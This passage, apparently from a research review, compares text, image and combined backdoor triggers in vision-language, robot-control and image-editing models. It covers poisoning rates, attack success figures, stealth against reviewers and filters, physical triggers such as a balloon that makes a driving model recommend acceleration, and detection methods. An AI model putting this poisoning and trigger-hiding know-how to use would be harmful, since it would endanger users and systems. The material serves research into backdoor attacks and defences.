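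The two effects combine in Qwen3.5. On street scenes and similar photographs, the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence and had 0.675 times the weight, so its overall contribution was 1.94 times as large. On documents, the text's contribution was 0.95 times the image's, so the model relied slightly more on the image. Much of the apparent preference for text in clean models may therefore be another effect of signal clarity.

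These studies are only indirect evidence about backdoors. A misleading passage supports a particular answer, but a trigger such as "BadMagic" has no such meaning before tuning. The image and text in a combined trigger don't conflict either, because both appear with the same response. Most importantly, the studies measure how a model uses inputs it already understands, whereas a backdoor depends on how quickly the model learns a new association during tuning. Tuning can also change the preference itself. Deng and colleagues reduced it by fine-tuning models on examples with added text.

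The backdoor results don't closely match the clean models' preferences for text or images. At 1% poisoning, the Hello Kitty overlay did better on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL for all five goals, even though clean LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed text far more often than clean Qwen2-VL-7B. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ, but it doesn't support the idea that a general preference for text determines which triggers work.

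### What changes when different parts are trained

*BackdoorVLM* also tests how tuning different parts of LLaVA-1.5 affects an image trigger. All six models trained on the noise square at 5% poisoning. Four used full fine-tuning, which updates the original weights of the chosen parts. The other two used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The table shows the ASR (%).

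| Parts tuned | Fixed refusal | Appended phrase | Jailbreak | Concept swap | Picture swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language backbone only | 99.6 | 91.6 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Backbone and projector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| All parts | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Backbone and projector, with LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
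| All parts, with LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

The trigger produced the fixed refusal almost every time, whichever parts the team tuned. When the team tuned only the encoder, the unchanged language backbone still wrote the attacker's exact sentence on 99.8% of inputs with the square. The encoder had learned to turn these pictures into vectors that made an ordinary backbone refuse. If the backbone had any preference for text, it did not prevent an image trigger from controlling the answer.

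Success on the picture swap depended much more on which parts of the model the team trained. The square's ASR was 59.5% when they tuned the backbone and projector, and 98.4% when they also tuned the encoder. The rare word had reached 98.4% on the same goal with a frozen encoder and only 200 poisoned examples. Training the encoder can therefore close the gap in ASR, although the square had five times as many poisoned examples as the word.

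A frozen encoder cannot fully explain the low score of 59.5%, because LoRA reached 93.6% without changing the encoder. The benchmark's team notes that each tuning method works best with its own training settings. The LoRA run may have learned faster, which would fit the idea that the square's signal is weak but usable. LoRA was not better in every case. When it changed all parts of the model, the model made the concept swap on only 21.1% of inputs with the trigger and on 12.8% of inputs without it.

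The experiment did not include a text trigger or a lower poisoning rate, so it does not show how the choice of tuned parts affects how many examples each type of trigger needs. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the rise from 59.5% to 98.4% on the picture swap is far larger than the unexplained gaps between the benchmark's two sets of results for the square.

The benchmark's attention maps strongly highlight the noise square, which is a little more evidence that the encoder passes on information about it. The team made the maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of a picture affects the output. But they mapped only two photographs, with models that had already learned the trigger. Maps from a failed image backdoor, or from a model trained on a combined trigger, would be more useful for understanding why a model does not learn a patch.

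### Why freezing the language model could reverse the order

The two designs give image and text triggers different access to trainable weights. In LLaVA-1.5's usual tuning, a trigger word passes through trainable weights from the start, while a trigger patch in the image first passes through the frozen encoder.

In OpenFlamingo, tuning changes only the module that condenses image features and the extra attention layers that feed those features into the language model. Both process the image, so tuning can directly strengthen the effect of a patch that already produces distinctive features. A trigger word passes through frozen language layers and can gain a new effect only where the extra attention layers combine text with image features.

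This could explain why the optimised patch worked with 58 poisoned examples and the text trigger did not. However, Liang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a trainable language model, so this is an inference from the design. The optimised patch may also have been a much stronger signal than the text trigger. A plain patch failed with the same number of examples, so access to trainable weights was not enough by itself.

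A simple test of the inference would be to tune only LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, keep the language backbone frozen, and compare the noise square with the rare word. The encoder never receives the words, so it could learn a text trigger only by producing image vectors that act as an instruction to refuse whenever the word appears. That seems much harder than learning to react to the square, so if the inference is right, the model should learn the image trigger first.

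### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies compares a word and a patch of equal signal strength. Researchers could estimate strength by measuring how far each trigger moves the vectors that enter the language backbone, relative to the normal variation between inputs. They could then train separate models on a word and a patch of similar strength, varying the number of poisoned examples. If signal strength explains the gap, both triggers should need about the same number of poisoned examples. If the word still needs far fewer, the backbone probably learns from text more easily.

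Changing the order of training could distinguish competition between the triggers from a preference for text. One model would learn the patch alone until it worked reliably, then continue training on examples with both the patch and the word, without negatives. A second model would learn the word first. Competition predicts that whichever trigger is learned first will dominate. In the logistic model, for example, a patch that contributes 10 to the logit leaves an error of only 0.007 for learning the word. A strong preference for text predicts that the word will take over even when the patch is learned first.

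## Whether the pattern holds in robot-control models and image generators

Researchers have also planted backdoors in image editors and robot-control models, which likewise take an image together with text. If models in general learn text triggers more readily than image triggers, these systems should too. Text triggers do have a very strong advantage in image editors. In robot-control models the result depends on the attack, and in one study the image trigger works clearly better.

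### A full task hijack in robot models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build one from a VLM and tune it on recorded demonstrations, so it learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement much as a VLM learns to predict the next word.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the three trigger types on the models OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. The attacker wanted the robot to complete a different task from the one instructed, and this takes a long sequence of correct movements. The text trigger was the word "magic" between asterisks, and the image trigger was a popcorn container in the scene. The team poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and tested the models in simulation on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of ten tabletop tasks.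 The main paper does not state the number of simulated trials. The table shows how often (%) the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Model | Text trigger | Image trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 86.4 | 50.4 | 75.4 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| π0-fast | 55.0 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| Average | 66.7 | 46.2 | 58.4 |

The text trigger outperformed the image trigger in all twelve pairings of model and task set. The average gap was 20 points, but it falls to about 14 without the pairing of OpenVLA and LIBERO-Goal, where the text trigger scored 100% and the image trigger 5.3%.

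Adding the image trigger to the text trigger lowered average success by 8.3 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to interaction between the two inputs during learning, but the average makes the drop look more reliable than it is. Text alone did better in seven pairings, the combination in four, and one was a tie. Three pairings, with gaps of 28 to 32 points, account for almost nine tenths of the total difference. The paper also reports two different success rates for the combined trigger on π0-fast at 4% poisoning on the same task set, 56.7% in one table and 43.3% in another.

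Competition between triggers should not cause a drop either, because a model that learned the word and ignored the container should do as well as one trained on the word alone. The safer reading is that the image half of the trigger did not help. The paper does not test the combined models with only the word or only the image, so it is unknown whether they used the image half at all.

The team also ran 200 trials on a real robot arm. The combined trigger worked half the time on models that completed ordinary tasks 60% of the time. For this attack, the team did not test the text or image trigger alone on the real arm, so the comparison of trigger types comes only from simulation.

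### A red dot that beats a word

In *TabVLA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order with a simpler goal, which was to make the robot open its gripper and drop whatever it was carrying within 0.05 seconds of the trigger appearing. (A later version of the paper calls the attack DropVLA.) The image trigger was a small red dot in the top left corner of the camera image, and the text trigger was the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction. They tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from one LIBERO task set, with three training runs per setting. The table gives the average ASR (%) and its spread across the runs.

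| Share of demonstrations poisoned | Image trigger | Text trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| 1.25% | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 57.3 | 99.7 ± 0.6 |
| 0.31% | 98.7 ± 2.3 | 31.2 ± 53.1 | 98.2 ± 2.8 |

The lowest rate amounts to a single poisoned demonstration. The dot still worked almost every time, while the word usually failed.

The wide spreads for text come from whole runs succeeding or failing, not from the word working on some inputs and not others. With three runs and scores between 0 and 100, a spread of 57 points around an average of 66.7% is possible only if two runs succeeded almost completely and one failed. Similarly, at 0.31%, one run succeeded and two failed. Across the two lower rates, the dot therefore worked in all six runs and the word in three of six. If both triggers were equally easy to learn, all three failures would fall on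 the word by chance about one time in eleven. The difference could therefore be due to chance, although the six combined runs, which also contained the dot, all succeeded too.

Testing each trigger alone gives stronger evidence. In the model trained on both triggers at 5%, the dot without the word had an ASR of 100%, and the word without the dot had an ASR of 1.0%. Even a clean model dropped the object in 3% to 4% of trials, so the word had no effect. At the same 5%, the word works perfectly when it is the only trigger. Walmer and colleagues saw the reverse in question-answering networks, where an optimised square that worked alone became useless beside a word. Here the image trigger kept the model from learning a text trigger it could otherwise learn, as we would expect if the triggers compete and the image is easier to learn. This result is hard to reconcile with a preference for text in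 every model of this kind.

It also undermines Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the wording of the text trigger hardly matters. A rare token, two ordinary words and a whole sentence all gave an ASR of at least 99.7%, but they tested each wording together with the dot, which would have produced the same scores by itself.

Xu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the training data made the dot so easy. Robot demonstrations repeat a few instructions over a huge variety of camera pictures, so the model may learn to give little weight to wording.

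The dot also sat at the same place in every poisoned picture, whereas the noise square in *BackdoorVLM* moved around. When Xu and colleagues moved the dot to the centre at test time, the ASR of the model trained on the dot alone fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, so the model had learned to respond to a dot in a particular place. Fading the dot to a fifth of its opacity made no difference.

The way the team poisoned the data may also matter. A demonstration has one instruction but many camera pictures, and the team altered every step at which the gripper was closed. One poisoned demonstration therefore contains "carefully" in a single sentence but the dot in many pictures. The model could easily learn to link the attacker's response to that one sentence and fail to recognise the word in other sentences.

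### How far the robot results conflict

The two robot studies share several authors, and *AttackVLA* reruns the gripper attack at 4% poisoning. On OpenVLA, the image trigger averaged 97.0% and the text trigger 94.5%. The two were also close on π0-fast, at 94.0% and 95.3%, but on SpatialVLA the image trigger averaged 73.8% and the text trigger 95.0%. Most of the models had thus learned both triggers at this rate, and in the original study both reached about 100% at 5% poisoning. The image trigger's clear advantage on OpenVLA appeared at lower poisoning rates, which the rerun did not include.

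The remaining difference between the studies is probably related to the image triggers. A dot pasted onto the camera picture looks the same throughout, but a popcorn container is part of the scene, so its appearance changes with the task and the camera angle, and the robot's arm may hide it. The trigger word stays in the instruction for the whole task. Losing sight of the trigger at times is a serious handicap for an attack whose goal takes many steps, but less so for one that only has to make the gripper open once.

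*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds to the mixed evidence on robots. It attacks models that gradually turn random noise into smooth movements. The paper reports that text triggers looked less viable in preliminary studies because such models are often "vision-dominant", so it uses image triggers such as an upturned cup. This is weak evidence for comparing text and image triggers, because it comes from a remark about early tests and the attacker also changes the training loss.

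*TrapVLA* (2026) used text triggers to cause specific failures, such as a gripper closing too early, and found that more poisoned data did not consistently make the backdoor easier to learn. A text trigger therefore does not guarantee a successful attack when the target behaviour is a small change in movement.

The choice of goal can matter more than the trigger. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) also aims at complete attacker-chosen tasks. It compared earlier attacks, including the combined trigger from *AttackVLA*, and the best succeeded only 15.5% of the time at 1% poisoning. Its own method reached 78.2%, but that method optimises the trigger and also controls how training updates the model. At the same poisoning rate, text and combined triggers in VLMs produced a fixed refusal almost every time.

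### Image editors

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction and returns an altered picture. The editors in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the picture and the instruction.

Wang and colleagues, whose attribution scores came up earlier, ran all their tests in *When One Modality Rules Them All* (March 2026) on one editor, InstructPix2Pix. The training data were photographs of faces, and the attacker wanted a picture of a cat. The team used three pairs of triggers:

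- a white box in the picture with the word "mignneko"
- a pair of glasses with "anonymous"
- a stop sign with "latte coffee"

It trained on each pair of triggers at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, in two ways. In the first, every poisoned example carried both triggers. In the second, equal numbers of poisoned examples carried only the text trigger, only the image trigger, or both, all with the cat as the target. The stated rate applies to each of these three groups, so a 5% rate means 15% of the data was poisoned.

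In this second arrangement at 5%, the white box received a credit of 0.006 and its word received 0.974. The stop sign did no better in any setting. Each image trigger could work when trained alone, although the paper does not give the poisoning rate for that check.

The glasses were less extreme, and their scores show what the low credits hide. Writing $\phi_I$ for the image's credit and $\mathcal{I}$ for the interaction, the definitions of the two scores give

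$$v(I) - v(\varnothing) = \phi_I - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{I}, \qquad v(T,I) - v(T) = \phi_I + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{I}$$

The first is the effect of the image trigger alone, and the second is what it adds once the text trigger is present. When every poisoned example carried both triggers, at a 5% poisoning rate, the glasses had a credit of 0.106 and an interaction of −0.219. Their effect alone was therefore 0.22, compared with 1.00 for the word, and they added practically nothing (−0.003) once the word was present.

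The interaction between triggers was negative in all 18 settings, which Wang and colleagues interpret as redundancy or interference. Redundancy alone is enough to explain it, because if the trigger word already produces the cat every time, adding a second trigger can't raise the success rate.

Besides the stronger text gradients that the team blames, the clean examples may also have favoured text. In these examples, the model received a face and a caption and had to return the same face unedited. The caption was therefore nearly useless for the ordinary task, so the model could learn a new meaning for a word. Because the model had to copy the picture faithfully, an image trigger had to override a strong tendency to reproduce whatever was there.

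Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanEdit*, tested four editors, so the text advantage is not peculiar to that setup. Three text attacks averaged between 90% and 92%, and five image attacks averaged between 50% and 72%. On every editor, the weakest text attack beat the strongest image attack. When the team simply combined a text and an image trigger, the model learned mainly the text. (The paper's abstract names the image as the side that often dominates, but its results show the reverse.)

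Guo and colleagues also blame stronger text gradients. They claim to prove that the image's share of the training updates shrinks to zero, but they argue only that the image updates stay smaller than the text updates by some factor, and a ratio below one need not approach zero.

Their remedy rescales the two gradients at each step so that the image gradient takes on the size of the text gradient, and vice versa. The team reports an attack success rate above 90% and describes the result as a backdoor that needs both triggers. But the published algorithm computes each gradient from an input with only one trigger, paired with the attacker's picture, which should teach the model to respond to either trigger alone.

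### What carries over to VLMs

The systems produce different kinds of output, which affects how far their success rates apply to VLMs. A fixed refusal is one short sentence, while a robot hijack requires many correct movements in changing conditions. The nearest VLM equivalent to a hijack is the concept swap, where the right output also depends on the picture and text triggers became much less reliable.

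Which parts of the model are trained seems to matter less. Developers of robot models usually freeze the vision encoder or tune it only lightly (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*), which is similar to the usual practice with VLMs. *AttackVLA*, *TabVLA* and Wang and colleagues all trained with LoRA. Text triggers were stronger in two of these studies and image triggers in the third, so LoRA alone does not determine which is stronger.

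The amount and variety of text may matter more. VLM tuning sets contain many different questions, so the model has to attend to wording, and a rare word appears in many different sentences even when the attacker poisons only 200 examples. Neither is true of a small robot dataset. If this is why the dot worked better than the text trigger, text triggers should also weaken in a VLM tuned on captioning data where almost every instruction is the same request to describe the picture. *TabVLA* poisons only one demonstration, but each altered step in it is a separate training example, so the count is not comparable to one poisoned example in a VLM.

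## How well each trigger stays hidden

An attacker gains little from a trigger that works every time if someone finds it first. Papers on backdoors often call an attack stealthy, but the word covers four different things:

- whether a reviewer or an automatic filter notices the poisoned examples
- whether anyone notices the trigger when the attacker uses it
- whether ordinary users set off the backdoor by accident
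- whether the tuned model performs differently from a clean one or has recognisably different weights

A trigger can be well hidden in one way and poorly hidden in another. The word "red", for example, looks harmless in a question, but users type it so often that they would set off the backdoor by accident.

### Poisoned examples under review

*BackdoorVLM* describes most of its triggers as designed for stealth, but does not report how often people or filters spot the rare word, the noise square or the faint overlay. It lists detecting poisoned data among the things its benchmark does not yet support well. Still, some differences in how well the triggers stay hidden follow from how an attacker makes the poisoned examples.

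A reviewer first has to come across an altered example. If a share $\rho$ of the data is altered and the reviewer reads $k$ examples at random, the chance of meeting at least one is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

A reviewer who reads 100 examples from the benchmark's mix of 200 poisoned and 20,000 clean ones has a 63% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The chance is 99% with the 1,000 poisoned examples that made the noise square work on LLaVA-1.5, and 95% for a combined trigger with 400 single-trigger negatives. The rare word is better hidden from this kind of review because it needs fewer examples. In a dataset the size of LLaVA-1.5's, the reviewer would have only a 3% chance of seeing one of 200 poisoned examples.

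The reviewer then has to recognise the example as poisoned. The best clue is often the attacker's response, which is the same whichever type of trigger is used. A refusal to name the colour of a bus looks odd, and a search for repeated responses would find 200 copies of the same sentence.

The triggers differ more in how easily a program can find them. A rare word is the same string in every poisoned example, so counting which words always appear with the same response would find it. An ordinary check for duplicate files would find the replacement picture. A noise square at changing positions leaves no identical string or file, so a filter would have to detect the pattern itself, which is probably harder than finding a rare word.

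Ordinary words are also harder to find by counting, because clean examples contain them too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, tested such triggers mainly on CLIP. Most of their tests used a search task in which the user supplies a picture and describes a change to it, and the system finds a picture that fits. The trigger was "flower" and the target was a picture of Hello Kitty. Of the 28,225 training examples, 116 contained the word, and the team gave all of them that target. The target then came first in 98.6% of searches with "flower". With the same number of poisoned examples, the rate was 62.4% with a white square as the trigger and 45.5% with an extremely faint white overlay.

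The word works less well if the attacker leaves some of its clean uses in place. In a medical question-answering test, ten training questions contained "gray". Changing the answers to all ten gave an ASR of 99.6%, and changing five gave 46.5%, close to the 100% and 50% predicted by the earlier formula for look-alikes, $M/(M+rN)$. An attacker who can only add examples cannot remove the clean uses. Removing them also makes the trigger easier to detect, because the word then always leads to the same target, and a word count would reveal that pattern.

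Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that scores training examples with CLIP and removes those with unusual scores. Clean and poisoned scores largely overlapped, so no threshold separated them well. But this test used the trigger word "tank" and a target picture that matched it. Hello Kitty, the target in the main attacks, matches neither of the trigger words "flower" and "red", so a filter might work better against those attacks.

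*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* describes BadSem, an attack triggered by a mismatch between the question and the picture, such as a question about a dog's tie beside a picture of a cat wearing one. The question and the picture each look ordinary, with no odd word or patch, so a reviewer has to compare them to find the trigger. A program can also make this comparison. To build its data, the BadSem team asked three VLMs whether the thing named in the question was in the picture, and kept the cases where at least two answered no.

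The attacker's response is much easier to notice. In the team's example, the backdoored model answers the question about the tie with "Bomb". The main tests used 250 poisoned examples alongside 5,000 clean ones, and 250 such answers would stand out even if the questions looked natural.

### Triggers in use

The BadSem paper compares its attack with seven others on four VLMs and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of ASRs for most of these attacks, each with 250 poisoned examples.

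| Trigger | What someone could notice | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One special word | An odd word in the question | 100 |
| One Chinese character | A foreign character in an English question | 100 |
| Biblical style | An oddly worded question | 60–86 |
| White square in a fixed corner | A small square | 0.2–2.7 |
| White square at a random position | A small square | 0.2–90 |
| Picture of a bomb over the photograph | A ghostly bomb across the whole scene | 98–100 |
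| Mismatch made by changing the question | A question that doesn't fit the picture | 99–100 |
| Mismatch made by editing the picture | A picture that doesn't fit the question | 91–99 |

A text trigger can work every time with a single character, whereas the only plain image trigger that works reliably is an overlay covering the whole photograph, which BadSem calls easily noticeable. Simple text triggers are therefore both easier to hide and more successful than simple image triggers. Subtle text is less reliable, though. The biblical style, which adds no odd word, fails on 14% to 40% of inputs.

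Small or faint image triggers can work in other conditions. The optimised patch on OpenFlamingo and the faded red dot on a robot-control model succeeded almost every time. The white overlay in Zhang and colleagues' search task was close to invisible and still worked nearly half the time.

The figures for mismatches come from a more lenient test than the others, because the team tried several mismatches on each pair of picture and question and counted a success if any of them set off the backdoor. If each try worked half the time, independently of the rest, five tries would give a success rate of about 97%.

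The team also tested whether models trained on edited pictures had learned to recognise a mismatch or only the traces of editing, by showing them unedited pictures with mismatched questions. In models trained on swapped objects, the backdoor still fired on at least 93% of these, so they had learned the mismatch. On one of the two question sets, the rate fell to between 40% and 71% for three of the four models trained on recoloured objects. Their backdoors probably depended partly on how the recolouring looked.

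Less visible image triggers also tend to be more fragile. When Siyuan Liang and colleagues extended their test with altered picture styles to three models, the blended overlay kept 98.6% of its usual success on average, MABA's image trigger 68.2% and a plain patch 31.8%. The team says MABA is better concealed than the overlay because its trigger changes position, but they base this on the design and report no detection rate.

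### Accidental activation

Walmer and colleagues consider the main advantage of a two-part backdoor to be that it is harder to activate by accident.

Suppose the text half occurs by chance in one input in 10,000 and the image half in one in 1,000, independently of each other. Write $p_T$ and $p_I$ for these two chances, and $a_T$, $a_I$ and $a_{TI}$ for the ASR with the text alone, the image alone and both. If the backdoor never fires without any part of the trigger, the share of ordinary inputs that set it off is

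$$m = p_T(1-p_I)\,a_T + p_I(1-p_T)\,a_I + p_T\,p_I\,a_{TI}$$

The last three rows of the table apply this to LLaVA-1.5 backdoors from the benchmark, trained with single-trigger negatives.

| Backdoor | Text-only ASR (%) | Image-only ASR (%) | ASR with both (%) | Accidental activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: needs both halves | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Ideal: text alone fires it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
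| Ideal: either half fires it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 909 |
| VL-Trojan, appended phrase | 0.2 | 0.0 | 96.8 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| VL-Trojan, fixed refusal | 9.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 1 in 106,000 |
| Rare word with noise square, fixed refusal | 79.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 1 in 12,600 |

A backdoor that needs both the image and the text trigger misfires a thousand times less often than one that the text alone sets off. Most of this benefit disappears if the text alone works even occasionally. VL-Trojan's fixed refusal is close to a two-part backdoor by the usual measures, but its text-only ASR is 9.3%, so it misfires only about eleven times less often than a plain text trigger. Without negatives, most combined triggers in the benchmark fire on the text alone, so they misfire no less often than a plain text trigger.

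The lowest rates in the table are also less certain than they look. An image-only ASR rounded to 0.0% may be anything below 0.05%, and a rate of 0.05% would add one misfire per two million inputs. The two halves of the trigger may not be independent either, because people ask about what is in their pictures. If the trigger word were a hundred times as common in questions about pictures that contain the image half, even the ideal two-part backdoor would misfire once in 100,000 inputs.

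Adding an image half to a text trigger helps more when the trigger word is common. An invented word such as "BadMagic" almost never occurs by chance, so an image half would prevent few accidental activations, and the negatives it requires make the poisoned data easier to find. In the fashion data that Zhang and colleagues used, however, the word "red" appears in 1,532 of 18,000 training examples, or about one in twelve. Adding an image half that occurs once in 1,000 inputs would reduce accidental activations from about one in twelve inputs to about one in 12,000.

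Some attackers want ordinary users to set off the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues consider a merchant who promotes one product whenever a customer types a common word. Because a very high success rate could make customers suspicious, they developed a way to weaken the backdoor by altering the poisoned images during training. In one test, this lowered the share of triggered searches that returned the target in the first ten results from 100% to 5.2%. The method requires access to the training process, which an attacker who only contributes data does not have.

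Mismatch triggers can misfire, activating the backdoor in some models even when the question fits the picture. With 100 poisoned examples, this happened on at most 1.1% of questions about objects but on up to 6.8% of questions about colours, with the highest rate in LLaVA-1.5 trained on recoloured pictures. In a similar test, adding matching examples with correct answers cut LLaVA-1.5's rate from over 4% to below 0.5%.

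Real mismatches between text and image are a bigger problem for the attacker, because users make mistakes. The BadSem paper mentions children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users and blurry photographs. If one question in 100 named something that was not in the picture, the backdoor could fire almost that often. This trigger may be one of the easiest to set off by accident, even though it is very hard to see in any single input.

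A badly learned trigger can also expose a backdoor, because the model may produce the backdoor's output when the trigger is absent. After tuning with the noise square at 1% poisoning, LLaVA-1.5 called a car a banana on 11.2% of inputs without the square. The equivalent rate was 10.1% for the wave pattern and 0.0% for the rare word. The added sentence also set off the backdoor when absent on Qwen2.5-VL, so the cause seems to be weak learning rather than the use of an image trigger. A model's owner might well notice a failed backdoor like this sooner than a successful one.

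### Performance and weights of the tuned model

At 1% poisoning, the benchmark's caption scores differ as little between triggers as its question-answering scores do. On LLaVA-1.5, the caption scores are between 125.6 and 126.8 for every trigger and goal.

The BadSem tests have a better baseline because they compare poisoned models with models tuned only on clean data. Relative to that baseline, accuracy ranged from 1.0 point lower to 1.0 point higher with the special word, and from 1.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher with the bomb overlay. Each test used 2,000 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

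Overall scores can hide a drop in accuracy on one kind of question. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on colour questions with matching pictures fell from 62.2% to 57.8% after training on recoloured pictures, at least partly because of the misfires. Carelessly made poisoned data can do more general damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, a language model wrote new descriptions around the trigger word without regard to the pictures. Ordinary searches then returned the right picture in the first five results 61.7% of the time, down from 70.5%, and triggered searches returned the attacker's target in the first five only 2.3% of the time.

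A defender could also look for traces of a backdoor in a network's weights. Walmer and colleagues tested this on the TrojVQA networks. For each trigger type, they took 120 backdoored and 120 clean networks, counted how many weights in the final layer fell into each of 50 size ranges, and trained seven simple classifiers on the counts. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random backdoored network above a random clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect classifier.

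| Trigger | AUC of the best classifier | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain square | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 58.6 |
| Word with plain square | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 77.2 |
| Optimised square | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 89.0 |
| Word with optimised square | 0.60 ± 0.13 | 91.8 |
| Word | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 100.0 |

None of the backdoors is easy to detect from the model's weights, and the true AUCs may be even lower than reported, since choosing the best of seven classifiers favours lucky results. Trigger types with a higher ASR also have a higher AUC, so detectability may depend more on how well the backdoor works than on whether the trigger is in the image, the text or both. However, the differences between trigger types are too small relative to their spreads to confirm this.

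Within a single network design, the AUC ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Each test had only 12 backdoored and 12 clean networks, so a perfect score could be luck. But some designs scored well across triggers, which is harder to attribute to chance, so a classifier built for one design might work where a general one fails. It is uncertain whether this would hold for VLMs. The final layer of the older networks chooses among whole answers, so a backdoor that always gives the answer "wallet" might change that layer detectably. But a VLM writes its answer one token at a time, and a fixed refusal uses common words that the final layer already produces in many other answers.

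## What the comparison means for attackers and defenders

A backdoor helps an attacker only if someone later gives the model the trigger, and that person may not be the attacker. The attacker therefore has to consider who will control the model's text and image inputs once it is in use, as well as how readily the model learns each kind of trigger.

### Who can present the trigger

A malicious chatbot user types the question and uploads the picture, so they can use any of the three trigger types. A text trigger is the obvious choice, because it works with few poisoned examples and the user only has to add a word. If the user wants a jailbreak from their own account, that word only has to get past an automatic filter. Wang and colleagues argue in *Under the Skin* that text triggers are easy to plant but hard to use, because they have to fit naturally into a sentence to get past readers and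 filters. This is true when somebody else reads the prompt.

A third party who supplies only images, such as a seller whose product photographs a shop's VLM describes or a pedestrian in front of a camera, needs an image trigger. The operator's software or another user writes the instruction, so the third party cannot add a rare word to it. A web page is a mixed case, because an assistant may copy the page's text into its prompt along with the pictures. Most combined triggers would be useless to someone who controls only the picture. In the benchmark's models trained without single-trigger negatives, the image half alone never had an ASR above 11.2%.

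A data contributor who knows nothing about the model can plant a rare word without preparation, whereas an optimised patch requires a vision encoder to optimise against. But plain image triggers, which need no optimising, sometimes work with few poisoned examples. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5, on 3,000 examples. The paper's supplement reports that a 30-pixel patch had an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%, which would be 30 poisoned examples. In *BackdoorVLM*, however, a noise square of the same size never produced the fixed refusal on LLaVA-1.5 with 200 poisoned examples.

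The patch always sat in the upper left of the picture, which probably made it easier to learn than a square that moves around. Which parts of the model were trained may matter even more. The projector processes only the image, so a text trigger would have had almost nothing trainable to act on. So a contributor who doesn't know which parts the developer will tune can't be sure that a text trigger will need fewer poisoned examples. The results at low poisoning rates are somewhat uneven, however. Another image trigger, a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture, had an ASR of 37.1% at a 10% poisoning rate and 57.0% at 1%.

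The contributor also needs someone to present the trigger to the model. If the contributor has no accomplice, the best trigger is a common word or object that ordinary users already include in their inputs.

### A trigger that can stand in the street

Driving is a case where an attacker might accept a trigger that is harder to learn. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) considered cars in which a VLM receives the camera picture and recommends an action, such as slowing down. The car's software writes the question, so a bystander cannot add a trigger word, and adding a digital patch would require access to the camera feed. A bystander can, however, carry an object such as a balloon into the camera's view. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, uses everyday objects as triggers to make the model recommend sudden braking or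 acceleration.

The attacker here supplies the finished model and controls its training. *BackdoorVLM* lists BadVLMDriver among the attacks that only need control of the data, but the attacker also sets the balance between poisoned and clean examples in the loss. Ni and colleagues used 3,000 street pictures with the trigger object edited in and the same 3,000 pictures without it, so half the tuning data was poisoned. The 3,000 poisoned examples are 15 times the 200 that are enough for a rare-word trigger in the benchmark.

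On 1,000 new street pictures with the trigger object edited in, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 ranged from 57.8% for a fire hydrant to 89.5% for a balloon, and averaged 74.3% over five objects and both actions. MiniGPT-4, whose language model stayed frozen, averaged 67.2%. LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding balloons. No car moved in these tests, because the figures count only the model's written advice, which a conventional planning module would still have to carry out.

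False activations are the attack's main weakness. With a balloon as the trigger and sudden acceleration as the target behaviour, the paper reports a false activation rate of 1.1% on ordinary images in one table and 0.3% in another. Even at 0.3%, a car that queried the model once a second would be told to accelerate suddenly about every five and a half minutes without a balloon present. A road test would probably expose this, but a standard benchmark would not, since the backdoored models scored between 79.55% and 79.68% on VQAv2, compared with 79.83% for the clean model.

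When Ni and colleagues left the clean copies of the street pictures out of training, the models recommended the attacker's action on more than 96% of ordinary pictures. An object in a street scene can work as a trigger, but in this case it took a large training effort by someone with full control of the model.

### Filtering unusual words

In principle, a text trigger is the easiest kind to filter out of a prompt. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

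$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

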